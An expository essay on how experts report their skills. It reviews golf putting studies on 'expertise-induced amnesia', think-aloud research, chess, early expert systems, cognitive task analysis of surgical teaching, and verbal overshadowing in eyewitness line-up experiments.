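### A typical putt and the last putt

In their first experiment, Beilock and Carr compared 16 members of a university golf team with 32 students who were new to golf, half of them athletes. Everyone putted repeatedly from one spot. Twice during the session, they listed the steps of a typical putt in order. After the 70th putt, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to imagine that a friend had just walked in, and to describe their last putt "in enough detail so that your friend could perform the same putt." The researchers said they wanted a sort of recipe. To discourage jargon, they told the golf team that the friend had only an ordinary knowledge of the game.

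One golf team member listed 16 steps for a typical putt, including reading the green from behind the ball and taking a practice swing. An account of the last putt from the same group included only seven steps, among them looking at the target, taking the putter back and swinging through the ball. The novices, by contrast, wrote more about the last putt than about putting in general.

The table gives the average number of steps in each account, along with the results of a second experiment in which some people used a misshapen putter.

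| Group | Typical putt | Last putt |
|---|---|---|
| *Experiment 1* | | |
| Novice students | 5.63 | 7.69 |
| Athletes new to golf | 6.25 | 6.75 |
| Golf team | 8.44 | 5.56 |
| *Experiment 2* | | |
| Novices, ordinary putter | 6.69 | 9.28 |
| Novices, misshapen putter | 6.67 | 9.11 |
| Experienced golfers, ordinary putter | 8.79 | 7.11 |
| Experienced golfers, misshapen putter | 10.30 | 11.89 |

Beilock and Carr used the term "expertise-induced amnesia" for the experts' sparse accounts of their last putt. According to the theory behind the term, the golfers, like the driver asked about the roundabout, hardly attended to the steps and so formed little memory of them, rather than forgetting them later.

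The totals combine two kinds of step: assessment steps, which involve judging the putt, such as reading the green or taking aim, and mechanics steps, which involve the body and the club, such as bending the knees or pulling the putter back. The golf team gave 3.69 assessment steps for a typical putt but only 1.37 for their last one. Their mechanics steps fell less, from 4.50 to 3.63, and that drop was not quite statistically significant. So the experts mostly left out judgement, although the theory fits movement best. The clearest evidence about movement is that the novice students gave 5.88 mechanics steps for their last putt, significantly more than the experts did.

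The experts may have left out judgement because, after 69 putts from one spot, there was nothing left to judge. Beilock and Carr anticipated this objection and removed from the golf team's general lists the assessment steps that the experiment had made pointless, such as reading the green, but kept those that every putt needs, such as taking aim. The pattern remained. It is harder to rule out that the experts left out judgement because they were describing the putt for a friend to copy. The friend would need to know where to aim, but not the thinking that led the golfer to aim there, so a good recipe would omit some of the judgement even if the golfer remembered it perfectly.

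Among the novices, students who wrote longer general accounts putted more accurately at the start (a correlation of −0.52 between the number of steps and the distance by which they missed), but the relationship had disappeared by putts 60 to 70. Beilock and Carr take this as a sign that beginners rely on knowledge they can state, and that they stop doing so surprisingly soon. The evidence comes from 16 people, and no other group showed such a relationship.

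All these scores are counts of the steps golfers listed, whether or not they took them. Like the driving instructor with the outdated rule, an expert could list a step she no longer follows, so the longer lists show only that experts had more to say about putting.

### A putter that experts had to think about

If experts report little about a putt because they focused little on it, making them focus on it should lengthen their reports. Beilock and Carr tested this in their second experiment with a "funny putter," which had an ordinary head on an S-shaped, oddly weighted shaft. It disrupted the practised stroke that experienced golfers had and novices lacked.

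The researchers recruited 36 golfers with at least two years of high school varsity golf and 36 people with no golf experience. Half of each group used the funny putter, which made four groups of 18. To make the task less repetitive, everyone putted from nine spots between 1.2 and 1.5 metres from a square of red tape.

The funny putter made no significant difference to the novices' accuracy. The experienced golfers became less accurate with it during practice and in the next test, though they still beat the novices. They also remembered more of the last putt, describing an average of 11.89 steps, compared with 7.11 for experienced golfers using an ordinary putter and about nine for the novices. This time the difference was in the movement. They reported 8.72 mechanics steps, compared with 4.94 for the experienced golfers using the ordinary putter.

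Everyone then took ten more putts. Just before the last one, the researcher told them to pay close attention because they would have to describe it. Experienced golfers with the ordinary putter now gave 8.60 steps, up from 7.11. The warning made no difference to those with the funny putter, who were presumably paying attention already. So experts had left out at least some steps of the earlier ordinary putt because they weren't paying attention to it. But even with the warning, they reported fewer mechanics steps than the novices did. Perhaps the parts of a practised stroke have merged so thoroughly that experts cannot easily pick them out, even when they try. Experts may also find the routine parts too obvious to mention to a friend.

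That last possibility also applies to the funny putter. A golfer with a bent club has made unusual adjustments, and a friend who wants to copy the putt would need to hear about them. The longer accounts could reflect a fuller memory or a putt that needed more explaining.

A study by Beilock, Wierenga and Carr (2002) avoids this difficulty by also measuring attention without asking golfers to describe anything. Golfers putted while listening for a target word in a series of spoken words. Unlike naming shapes in the ice hockey experiment, listening did not compete with watching the ball. Afterwards, the golfers took a surprise test of whether they recognised words they had heard.

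With the ordinary putter, according to Beilock's summary, experienced golfers putted as accurately while listening to words as they did without them, and recognised the words as well as when listening was their only task. Novices got worse at both tasks when doing them together. With the funny putter, the experienced golfers again gave long accounts of particular putts, but they putted less accurately while listening and recognised fewer words. They remembered more of the putt but had less attention for anything else, which is what we would expect if attention produces the memory. In a second experiment, novices who had trained at the task fell between untrained novices and experienced golfers.

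This is better evidence than the length of a written description. It shows that an experienced golfer making short, repeated putts has attention to spare, but the golfer may still be thinking about the putt. Someone can recognise a word heard a few minutes ago and still have spent a moment judging the distance.

### The case for experts remembering more

Anders Ericsson's model of verbal reports predicts that practice leaves fewer intermediate results to report, but he came to think that expert performance is an exception. In 1995, he and Walter Kintsch set out an alternative, the theory of long-term working memory. According to the theory, experts get around the limits of working memory by quickly storing relevant information in long-term memory, in a form they can retrieve while still performing. A golfer could judge the slope, then the distance, then the speed of the green, and still recall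 the slope when choosing how hard to hit the ball.

The theory also treats motivation as important. Arsal, Eccles and Ericsson, in *Cognitive Mediation of Putting*, contrast expert performance with everyday tasks such as tying shoelaces. People practise tying their laces until the result is good enough, then are glad to do it without thinking. Someone who wants to keep improving cannot let the skill become automatic, because they have to notice what they are doing in order to change it. So experts resist automaticity and keep the ability to monitor, evaluate and adjust their performance. The theory predicts that experts will have more thoughts than weaker players, and more still when the task gets harder.

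Many stories from sport seem to support it. Pacific Standard's *Should Athletes Train Their Memories?* describes golfers who recall a particular approach shot years later and baseball players who remember sequences of pitches. Ericsson told the magazine that elite athletes remember their sport better than other people, but that improving memory does not necessarily improve performance. *The Not-So-Dark Side of Expertise* (Johnson, Simpson and Brady, 2025) reports that chess masters are better than weaker players at recognising positions, and that radiologists are better at recognising mammograms. It adds that expertise can also produce false memories. After studying a list of some National Football League teams, American football experts are more likely than novices to "remember" teams that were not on it.

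None of this directly contradicts Beilock and Carr. A golfer who remembers a shot that finished three feet from the hole remembers a situation and a result, which is different from remembering what the wrists did. Beilock and Carr compare golfers using the funny putter to chess masters. In their view, expertise improves memory for whatever the expert attends to, and an ordinary putt gets little attention. The two theories differ on how much of a normal putt an expert attends to.

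### Golfers who thought aloud

Arsal, Eccles and Ericsson had 52 students who played golf say their thoughts aloud as they putted. The 26 more-skilled players had an average handicap of about 4, and the 26 less-skilled players had an average of about 23. A handicap is roughly the number of strokes over par that a player needs for a round, so a lower one is better.

Participants first spent 15 to 20 minutes learning to think aloud, with feedback until they stopped explaining and describing. They then putted over about one metre or two metres, with or without added stress. In the stressful condition, they heard that a golf professional would examine their stroke on video and that the best scores could win up to $100. Each golfer took 40 putts, taking two from the same spot before moving to a new one. They stayed silent for one pair in every five so that the researchers could check whether talking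 affected their play. They holed about as many putts either way, but took about 22 seconds when talking and 18 when silent.

The transcripts showed the opposite pattern from Beilock and Carr's questionnaires. More-skilled golfers voiced an average of 5.97 thoughts about the task per putt, compared with 4.08 for less-skilled golfers. They also voiced more thoughts about strategy (an average of 1.47 versus 0.67), meaning judging the putt ("this is about 6 feet") or deciding how to play it ("more strength into my swing"). The groups did not differ significantly in thoughts about mechanics, such as "elbow inward," and each voiced about one per putt.

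Both groups also voiced more thoughts on the more difficult long putts than on short ones, and the increase was greater for the more-skilled golfers, from 5.58 to 6.37. The more-skilled golfers voiced more thoughts on the first putt from a new spot than on the second putt from there, whereas the less-skilled golfers voiced about as many on both. Arsal and colleagues conclude that skilled golfers control their putting by thinking, especially when they have to adapt. If they had just retrieved a ready-made response, a longer putt should not have given them more to think about.

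Some of the difference in the totals may be less interesting than it looks. Only about one of the two extra thoughts was about strategy. The total also includes evaluations of the previous putt ("that one rolled well"), reminders to concentrate, and remarks too vague to classify. The more-skilled golfers also took about 20% longer over each putt, which gave them more time to talk, though they voiced nearly 50% more thoughts. The researchers knew which golfers were skilled, and Arsal and colleagues concede that someone could have unintentionally encouraged the better players to say more, although all the instructions were the same.

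The less-skilled golfers were also very different from Beilock and Carr's novices. They had played for nearly six years on average and may have stopped attending to much of the stroke by then. If beginners think a lot about their hands and feet but occasional and serious golfers both think little about them, comparing the last two groups would show no difference in how much they think about mechanics, as Arsal and colleagues found.

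### How much the question shaped the answer

Arsal and colleagues think the two studies disagree because Beilock and Carr used the wrong kind of question. Asking a golfer to describe a putt so that a friend can repeat it calls for a Level 3 report in Ericsson and Simon's scheme. The seven-step account from the golf team includes looking at the target, taking the putter back and swinging through the ball. An onlooker could have written nearly all of it, so it fails Nisbett and Wilson's test. The golfer might well have written the same steps about any other putt that day.

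This is a serious objection to treating the accounts as records of thought, but it explains less well why the experts wrote so little. A golfer who had forgotten the putt and reconstructed it from general knowledge should have written a long account, since the golf team knew more steps than anyone. Yet they listed more than eight steps for a typical putt and fewer than six for the last one. They left steps out, either because they did not remember them or because they thought the friend did not need them.

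The objection also draws on a meta-analysis by Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011), which pooled the results of many studies to compare ways of getting people to report their thoughts. Thinking aloud slowed people down but did not significantly affect their accuracy, whereas explaining what they were doing changed their performance. This supports the new study's use of thinking aloud. It applies less directly to the old study, because Beilock and Carr's golfers wrote about a putt they had already taken and did not know they would be asked about. Explaining could have changed their account of that putt, but not the putt itself. The finding is a bigger concern for the later putt, which the golfers knew in advance they would have to describe.

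Arsal and colleagues also point out that people write differently from how they speak, and that they may forget details of a putt before describing it. Both problems could make all the accounts less trustworthy. But because they would affect novices as well as experts, they do not explain why experts wrote more than novices about typical putts and less about the last one.

The best-supported objection is that the golfers repeated the same putts. On a course, golfers get one chance at each putt. In Beilock and Carr's first experiment, the golfers described their 70th putt from the same spot, and in the second they had putted from each of the nine spots about eight times on average. Arsal and colleagues found that a single repetition reduced strategy thoughts from 1.27 to 0.82, averaged across the two groups. They cite a study by Toner and Moran (2011) in which 18 expert golfers took 15 putts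 from one place before being asked to voice their thoughts. The golfers produced only 39 thoughts in total, and the most common was "just look at the target." They were also not trained to think aloud, so repetition may not fully explain the low number.

Repetition would particularly reduce the need for judgement, which made up most of what the golf team left out. Jack Nicklaus, a former world-class player, wrote that he took a long time over his putts because he had to consider the speed, the line and the grain of the grass. He would have had little left to consider after 70 putts from one spot on a laboratory green.

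### Chess without the movement

Chess is a useful comparison because moving a piece takes no skill, so only choosing the move could become automatic. Barr (2024), in *An Analysis of Expertise-Induced Amnesia*, recruited 30 players online from chess clubs and classed those with an Elo rating above 1900 as highly skilled and those below 1400 as competent. A player's Elo rating rises and falls with their results against other rated players, and a strong club player has a rating of about 1900.

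Players chose moves in ordinary positions at a moderate pace, in ordinary positions at high speed, or in positions with the pieces scattered at random. Like the funny putter, the random positions were meant to make strong players think through each step, in this case by removing familiar patterns. The players also described how they chose a move in general and how they had chosen a particular one. Barr scored each description from 0 to 4 by counting how many phases of thought it mentioned. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot had identified these phases by observing that players first take in the position, then try out possible moves, examine a favourite more deeply, and finally check that it is best.

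Barr reports that expertise-induced amnesia also occurs in chess. The study split 30 players across two skill levels and three conditions, with only about five in each group, so the result needs a larger test. The score out of 4 is also coarse. And if a strong player saw a good move at once and skipped the deeper examination, a description without that phase would be accurate. The omission would support the idea that practice removes steps, but it would not be a failure of memory.

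The result is compatible with chess masters' famous memory for positions. They remember where the pieces stood, which they had to attend to and understand. Barr asked players about the stages of their own thinking, which they don't need to notice to choose a move.

### Where the findings really conflict

The two studies found similar amounts of thought about how to judge a putt. On Beilock and Carr's questionnaire, golf team members gave an average of 1.37 assessment steps for their last putt, and Arsal's more-skilled golfers voiced an average of 1.47 thoughts about strategy. The categories are not identical, so the match may be partly luck, but nothing here suggests that thinking aloud uncovered much strategy that the questionnaire had missed. Arsal and colleagues' results do contradict Beilock and Carr's explanation that experts have extensive knowledge of putting but do not use it during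 the performance itself. Arsal's golfers talked about distance and line as they prepared, and did so more when the putt was longer, so they were evidently using some of that knowledge.

There is less dispute about the movement. Arsal and colleagues cite a proposal by Christensen, Sutton and McIlwain (2016) that experts keep conscious control of strategy but need much less of it for movements that stay the same each time. A driver may brake without thinking about her foot while thinking hard about the lorry ahead. The golf results fit this division well. Skilled golfers consider the putt before they strike the ball, but afterwards they say very little about their hands and arms unless they used a bent putter.

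Findings still conflict on whether beginners can report more about the movement than experts. Beilock and Carr found that beginners reported about two more steps. Arsal and colleagues found no significant difference, but they tested no beginners. They also recorded what golfers thought during a putt, whereas Beilock and Carr tested what golfers could recall afterwards, and someone could voice a thought and then forget it. The missing experiment would have complete beginners and experts think aloud during putts they had never tried before, then ask them without warning what they remembered.

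## What experts leave out when they teach

In the 1970s, computer scientists were building expert systems, programs meant to match a specialist at a narrow task such as diagnosing lung disease. The specialist's knowledge was stored in if–then rules, similar to those in Anderson's theory, which someone first had to identify. Edward Feigenbaum (1977), whose group at Stanford University had been building such programs since 1965, called finding these rules "the bottleneck problem" in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that a specialist "knows more than he is aware of knowing," and had concluded that specialists were unable, rather than unwilling, to share much of their knowledge.

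Feigenbaum also found that a patient questioner could uncover this knowledge by working through many specific cases. One of his examples is PUFF, a program that interpreted breathing tests. Engineers worked with a lung physiologist through 100 cases, chosen to cover the range of diseases. Whenever a rule emerged, they added it to the program and ran more cases. Gaps in the rules, and the wrong diagnoses they caused, sometimes surprised and sometimes frustrated the physiologist. In fewer than 50 hours with him, the engineers gathered 55 rules that no medical textbook recorded. On 150 new cases, the program agreed with expert interpretations about 90% to 100% of the time, depending on the disease and on how strictly the researchers defined agreement.

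Another program, TEIRESIAS, helped specialists correct a system that diagnosed infections. When a specialist disagreed with a diagnosis, TEIRESIAS took them back through the system's reasoning until they found the error, then helped them change a rule or add one. Spotting a mistake in someone else's reasoning may be easier than listing one's own rules from scratch.

Some builders of these systems were less careful. *First generation expert systems* (1988), a review of the methods, criticizes them for often overvaluing textbooks and experts' own accounts of how they solve problems. An expert who confidently states a rule she no longer follows, like the driving instructor with her clutch, would have misled them.

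### How cognitive task analysis works

Many people who design training now use cognitive task analysis, which is structured interviewing and observation meant to recover the steps and decisions experts leave unstated. *Cognitive Task Analysis* (Brown, Power and Gore, 2024) describes it as a family of methods that grew out of an older technique for interviewing people about important incidents. Cognitive task analysis uses an incident to find out what someone was thinking, whereas the older technique records what they did.

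Suppose an analyst wants to know how a driving instructor decides when to shift to a lower gear. He reads the manual, watches some lessons and asks her to divide the job into a few broad stages. Laura Militello (2026), in *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*, calls this outline a task diagram. The analyst then asks about specific occasions, preferably difficult ones, because a question about driving in general tends to get a textbook answer. The instructor remembers a wet evening when a pupil entered a bend too fast, and she and the analyst make a timeline of what happened.

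The analyst now goes through the timeline point by point. He asks what she noticed just before she told the pupil to change down, what else she could have done, and what a beginner would have missed. If she says the engine sounded wrong, he asks what it sounded like. He puts her answers in a table that lists the difficult parts of the task, the common mistakes in each, and the cues and strategies she relies on.

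The interviewer asks other driving instructors the same questions and merges their accounts. If one instructor brakes before changing down and another does both together, the interviewer has to decide whether one of them is mistaken or both methods work. He then checks the merged account, for instance by comparing it with recordings of lessons or showing it to instructors who weren't interviewed.

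*Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues, 2008) cites an estimate that a trained analyst needs 30 to 35 hours to capture one hour of focused expertise, and a recommendation to interview two to five experts.

The method has the same weaknesses as the reports it relies on. Asking about a particular evening may help the instructor remember what she noticed. But many of the analyst's questions are about reasons, which makes them Level 3 questions in Ericsson and Simon's scheme, and the instructor may answer with a plausible theory instead of a memory. Merging several instructors' accounts won't remove an error they all share.

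### Surgeons who were told to be thorough

Sullivan and colleagues used cognitive task analysis to measure how much surgeons leave out when they teach. They filmed three colorectal surgeons performing a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible scope, while junior doctors watched. The surgeons' department regarded all three as outstanding teachers. The researchers told them to think aloud and describe the steps and decisions as thoroughly as possible. Afterwards, each surgeon described the procedure again from memory, trying to add anything they had missed. An analyst who had studied the films then interviewed them in detail.

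The researchers used the interviews to draw up a checklist of 26 essential steps and another of decisions. They checked the films to see how many of these items each surgeon had mentioned while teaching. They scored the steps twice, counting how often the surgeon said what to do and how often the surgeon explained how to do it.

| Surgeon | Said what to do | Explained how to do it | Described the decision |
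|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

The paper gives the number of decisions as 14 in some places and 16 in others. The percentages fit 16 better, which would mean that the surgeons described about seven, four and six decisions.

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports a similar study of cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation to open an airway through the front of the neck. Researchers filmed three experts teaching it, then interviewed them and three more surgeons, and produced a standard list of 46 items: 14 pieces of clinical knowledge, 27 actions and five decisions.

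While teaching, the experts left out an average of 71% of the clinical knowledge, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. They explained how to carry out an action only 13% of the time. Across all three kinds of item, they mentioned about 40% of the list. In the interviews, they described 44% of it before the interviewer prompted them and 66% afterwards.

In both studies, the surgeons were more likely to say what to do than how to do it. This fits the evidence from golf, where experts say little about the movements of an ordinary putt. But how to do something usually takes longer to explain, and a junior doctor standing next to the surgeon can see some of it.

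### What the 70% figure measures

Writers on training often say that experts leave out 70% when they teach, but they disagree about what the figure measures. *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills* (Yates, Feldon and Clark) gives the most precise version, that experts leave out about 70% of their decisions when they explain how to do a complex task. MindEdge, an online learning company, writes that experts "can't tell you 70% of what they do." The blogger Donald Clark (2021) writes that around 70% of what experts do is automatic, done without much self-awareness.

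These are three different claims. An expert can leave out a decision she could easily have described, and she can describe an action she performs automatically. The version by Yates and colleagues covers only the decisions that a description omits. The other two turn this into a claim about what experts are able to say or how their minds work.

MindEdge credits the figure to a study by Richard Clark and colleagues. Clark, an education researcher at the University of Southern California, also took part in the colonoscopy study. He wrote *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (Clark, Pugh and colleagues, 2012) with another group of surgeons and researchers. That paper is also about how experts describe what they do, and it states that they often omit critical information about their judgements, analysis and decisions.

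When teaching cricothyrotomy, experts left out 73% of the decisions and 71% of the clinical knowledge, the closest surgical results to 70%. The colonoscopy surgeons left out between 57% and 75% of the decisions. So 70% is a fair summary of the share of decisions these six surgeons did not mention, but it is a poor basis for a general law. The cricothyrotomy list had only five decisions, so mentioning one more would have lowered a surgeon's omission rate by 20 percentage points. The same experts left out only about half of the actions.

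### Whether they could not say it or did not say it

Sullivan and colleagues explain the omissions by arguing that experts have "literally lost access" to the behaviours and decisions involved in the skill. Their own method is evidence against this, because they built the checklists from interviews with the same three surgeons. At least one of the surgeons must therefore have been able to describe most of the "lost" items when asked the right question. The cricothyrotomy experts likewise described about ten more items once the interviewer prompted them. Some of the increase may have come from experts agreeing with a plausible suggestion, but it is unlikely that all of it did.

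The colonoscopy researchers told the surgeons to be thorough because they knew that teachers simplify for beginners. They also argue that the surgeons had a second chance to fill the gaps when they described the procedure from memory. But the percentages in the table count only what the surgeons said on film, so they do not show how much the surgeons added from memory.

Surgeons may also have left out some checklist items for more ordinary reasons. The steps include obtaining the patient's consent and checking that the equipment works, which a surgeon may have done before the lesson or thought too obvious to mention. The decisions include choosing between two kinds of wire loop, or snare, and working out whether the scope is having trouble getting past a particular bend. If the patient had no polyps and the scope went round easily, the surgeon had little reason to talk about either. The paper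 gives only totals, so nobody can tell how many omissions were of this kind. Sullivan and colleagues suggest that the surgeons might have recalled more with a more difficult procedure.

MindEdge mentions another possible reason, the "curse of knowledge," or the difficulty of imagining that other people do not know what one knows. A surgeon affected by it could describe a step but would not think to.

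A list merged from several experts can also make one of them look more forgetful than they are. If surgeon A always performs a step that surgeon B's technique does not need, B will appear to have omitted it. The colonoscopy researchers had no independent standard for the procedure, relied on surgeons from a single institution and used only one analyst. They acknowledge that different experts might have given different results. The cricothyrotomy researchers brought in three additional surgeons. This makes the list less dependent on the people whose teaching they scored, but it also makes it more likely that an apparent omission is a difference in technique.

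The surgical results best fit the explanation that the question was poor, one of the five reasons why someone may be unable to describe a skill. The surgeons could say much more when asked about particular decisions than when they had to give a complete account on their own. The omissions are still a practical problem because a junior doctor who does not know which decisions are missing cannot ask about them. Sullivan and colleagues also note that learners are often reluctant to speak up.

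### Whether the training works better

If cognitive task analysis recovers useful knowledge, people taught from its results should do better than people taught with an ordinary lesson. According to Sullivan and colleagues, only two randomised studies had tested this in surgery by 2008, one of them on an operation to open the windpipe. In both, trainees learned more from a course based on the method.

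Some later claims are much larger. LearnLab's *Cognitive task analysis* quotes a meta-analysis with an average effect of 1.72 standard deviations and an average gain of 75.2% in performance after training. An effect that size would be exceptional for a comparison between two reasonable courses. The analysis also included a statistical test comparing scores before and after training, which cannot show how much cognitive task analysis added because most people improve after any training. Richard Clark makes a more useful comparison in *Cognitive task analysis for expert-based instruction in healthcare*, where he puts the average gain in learning at 45% over teaching based on existing ways of analysing a task.

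Militello describes how the method was used more recently to train doctors at a children's hospital to recognise sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Her team asked experienced doctors about actual cases and listed the cues those doctors had used, such as signs of poor circulation in the hands and feet. The team then turned the cases into scenarios for the hospital's simulation centre. Militello reports that the training improved recognition of sepsis and patient outcomes.

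Militello and Clark both promote the method they are assessing, as do many people who evaluate training. A more important problem is that a course based on cognitive task analysis usually differs from an ordinary one in several ways. It may be better organised, come with a written checklist or give trainees more practice on realistic cases. Those differences could help trainees even if the interviews revealed only what the teachers would have said anyway. To isolate the value of the recovered knowledge, researchers could give two groups the same course for the same length of time, but leave out of one version the items that experts mentioned only when prompted.

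Trainees who studied the checklist from the analysis have an advantage if examiners mark them with that same checklist. Patients' recovery, or the judgement of surgeons who have never seen the checklist, would be a fairer measure.

### What the questions still miss

Even after prompting, the cricothyrotomy experts left out 34% of the standard list. This figure does not measure how much of their knowledge was inaccessible, because the researchers had put each missing item into words, usually with another surgeon's help, and some items may have been steps that the expert did not use. The figure also excludes anything that all the surgeons did but none could describe, since it would not be on the list.

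Finding the knowledge that experts leave out requires a standard independent of their answers. PUFF provided one, because the engineers could run its rules on new cases. If the rules had given the wrong diagnosis where the physiologist was consistently right, he would have had to be using something he had not told them. The high agreement suggests that little of importance was missing for this task, but it does not prove that he reached his diagnoses by those rules, since different reasoning can lead to the same answer.

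Researchers can sometimes derive rules from data instead of interviewing experts. Feigenbaum's group wrote a program, META-DENDRAL, that used recorded measurements to work out rules for how molecules break apart in a laboratory instrument. In some tests, it found the same rules that the group had earlier obtained from expert chemists. But because these rules describe molecules, they don't show how chemists think or whether chemists use rules they haven't mentioned.

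A more direct test would be to remove a cue and see whether performance changes. Suppose a driver never mentions the engine when she explains how she decides when to change gear. Researchers could turn off the engine sound in a simulator. If her gear changes became less well timed, the sound must have been guiding her. They could then ask her about the sound directly, play her different engine sounds and have her choose between them. If she still could not identify what she had been responding to, they would have good reason to think that more questioning would not help.

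Some knowledge may be easier to teach without putting it into words. The British Psychological Society describes a study of how people learn to classify things, in which the researchers suggest teaching only the parts of expert judgement that experts can state and leaving the rest to practice. Their example is a simple rule that more than five calcifications (small deposits of calcium) per cubic centimetre need further evaluation. Trainees could start with this rule and refine their judgement by seeing many cases. The task in the study was simpler than real medical work, so the suggestion still needs testing there. The need for practice is less controversial for physical skills. The colonoscopy checklist includes deciding how hard the surgeon can push without causing harm, and a trainee who has read a good description of that limit still has to learn what it feels like.

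## How describing a face can impair recognising it

Psychologists call it verbal overshadowing when describing something in words makes a person worse at recognising or performing it later. The best-known evidence comes from eyewitnesses. Analysts who ask surgeons to explain what they usually leave unsaid assume that describing a skill does not harm it, and this evidence counts against that assumption.

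### The robbery video

Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990), in *Verbal overshadowing of visual memories*, showed people a 44-second video of a simulated bank robbery. In their first experiment, everyone then spent 20 minutes on an unrelated task. Afterwards, half wrote a description of the robber, while the other half listed US states and their capitals. Finally, everyone looked at a line-up of eight photographs, which always included the robber, and either picked him out or said that he was not present.

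Of the 44 people who had listed capitals, 28 (64%) picked the robber, compared with 17 (39%) of the 44 who had described him. The gap is 25 percentage points, though writers usually call it a 25% deficit. Describing the robber actually cut the number of correct choices by nearly 40%. The result surprised psychologists because going over something in one's mind normally helps one remember it.

Face recognition is a useful test because nearly everyone has practised it for years and faces are hard to put into words. People recognise a face mainly by how it looks as a whole, but a description lists the hair, the nose and the chin. Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes show how little such a list conveys in *The Effects of Verbal Descriptions on Performance in Lineups and Showups*. They gave 128 people a description of a robber written by someone who had seen the robber in a video. These people had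 not seen the video themselves, and were asked to find the robber among eight photographs. Random guessing would succeed about 13% of the time. The success rate was 14% with descriptions written straight after the video and 3% with descriptions written 20 minutes later.

*Why do words hurt?* (Chin and Schooler, 2008) reports a 1995 study by Fallshore and Schooler in which describing a face impaired recognition of faces of the viewer's own race but not of other races. People tend to process faces of other races feature by feature, so describing them may interfere less with recognition.

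These experiments test only whether describing a face impairs recognising it. They cannot show that practice takes away the ability to describe a skill, because nobody learns to recognise faces from stated rules.

### Repeating the experiment in 31 laboratories

Other researchers repeated the result with mixed success. Meissner and Brigham (2001), in *A meta-analysis of the verbal overshadowing effect in face identification*, combined 29 comparisons involving 2,018 people and found a small but statistically significant impairment. A later re-analysis estimated the impairment at about 12 percentage points, which may be too high. Francis argued in 2012 that the published studies included more significant results than such small samples should produce, which suggests that failures to find the effect had gone unpublished.

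In *Registered Replication Report*, Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and colleagues (2014) measured the effect across 31 laboratories in ten countries. The laboratories followed one protocol and registered their plans before collecting data. Schooler supplied the original video, line-up and instructions. Participants spent five minutes writing either a description of the robber in the video or a list of countries and capitals, and 20 minutes on a crossword. The analysis covered only White participants aged 18 to 25, because the robber was White.

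The protocol contained a mistake. Participants described the robber straight after the video and then did the crossword, whereas in the original first experiment people had waited 20 minutes before describing the robber and had then gone straight to the line-up. A participating laboratory noticed the mistake, and the organisers decided, before anyone had analysed the results, to run the study again in the original order. Of the laboratories, 22 completed the second round.

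The table gives the percentage of people who made each choice. For the replications, it adds up the counts from all the laboratories.

| | Chose the robber | Chose a wrong face | Said "not present" |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Original first experiment* | | | |
| Described the robber | 39 | 36 | 25 |
| Listed capitals | 64 | 23 | 14 |
| *Replication, described at once* | | | |
| Described the robber | 51 | 22 | 27 |
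| Listed capitals | 55 | 26 | 19 |
| *Replication, described after 20 minutes* | | | |
| Described the robber | 38 | 25 | 37 |
| Listed capitals | 54 | 25 | 21 |

People who described the robber immediately were 4 percentage points less likely to pick him than people who had listed capitals (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 7.2). People who described him after 20 minutes were 16 points less likely to do so (12.1 to 20.5).

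The smaller deficit emerged only when the results from about 3,700 people were combined. None of the 31 laboratories found a clear effect by itself, and in about a third of them the people who had described the robber did slightly better. With the 20-minute wait, the people who had described him did worse in all 22 laboratories, by between 1 and 29 points.

### Why the timing mattered

Moving the crossword meant that people described the robber after 20 minutes, from an older memory, and then went straight to the line-up. Alogna and colleagues point out that they can't tell from their results which of these two changes caused the larger deficit.

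There is some evidence that the effect wears off after the description. In three experiments on how describing a face affects identification, reported in *The effect of the cognitive interview on face identification accuracy*, Finger and Pezdek (1999) found less impairment when people waited between the description and the line-up. Finger later replaced the wait with listening to music or working on a maze, and found that either activity also reduced the impairment.

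The answer is important to the police. If the effect wears off quickly, it should seldom affect identifications, because witnesses rarely see a line-up immediately after describing someone. But if the effect comes from describing an older memory, it could impair many identifications, because witnesses also rarely describe a criminal immediately after the crime. An experiment could separate the two explanations by adding a second 20-minute wait, between the description and the line-up. If the deficit stayed near 16 points, the cause would be the age of the memory. If it fell towards 4, the cause would be the short gap before the line-up.

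Schooler (2014), in *Turning the Lens*, responded that the 16-point deficit proved the effect was genuine and not a product of selective publication. He had thought that either outcome would support him, since a successful replication would support his original finding and a failure would support the "decline effect," his term for the way published effects shrink when researchers repeat the studies. He believes that the replications showed some decline too, because in the 1990 paper the deficit was large with either order of tasks. In that paper's fourth experiment, 49% of the people who described the robber at once and then waited ten minutes picked him out, compared with 71% of those who had not described him.

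Luck could explain the decline. When a small study finds a large effect, the result is often partly luck, and a larger repeat then finds a smaller effect. The fourth experiment had fewer than 40 people in each group, and its confidence interval ran from less than 1 point to 44, so its result is consistent with a true deficit of 4 points. Schooler accepts that luck could account for the decline but says he feels that "something else may be going on." He bases this on similar experiences with other experiments, which luck would also produce.

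### Three explanations

Chin and Schooler review three explanations of how describing a face could lead to fewer correct choices.

The original explanation was that the description takes the place of the visual memory. Someone who wrote "thin nose" may look for a thin nose in the line-up, even if the robber's nose was ordinary. The visual memory need not disappear. *Attenuating verbal overshadowing*, by Brandimonte, Schooler and Gabbino, describes an experiment from the 1990 paper in which putting the face into words did less harm when people had only a short time to recognise it. This would make sense if people first recall the face as they saw it and only then turn to their own words.

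If people are relying on their own words, the least accurate descriptions should do the most harm. Some results fit this prediction. Meissner, Brigham and Kelley found the strongest effects when they made people fill 25 lines, even if they were guessing. Finger and Pezdek found that a long, detailed interview produced more incorrect details, and that people who gave more incorrect details did worse at the line-up. But several other studies found no connection between the quality of a description and later recognition.

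Two studies also conflict with this explanation, which implies that only the face a person described should become harder to recognise. Dodson and colleagues showed people a man's face and a woman's face, and found that describing either one impaired recognition of both. In a study by Westerman and Larsen, describing a car made people worse at recognising a face, an effect that inaccurate words about the face could not have caused.

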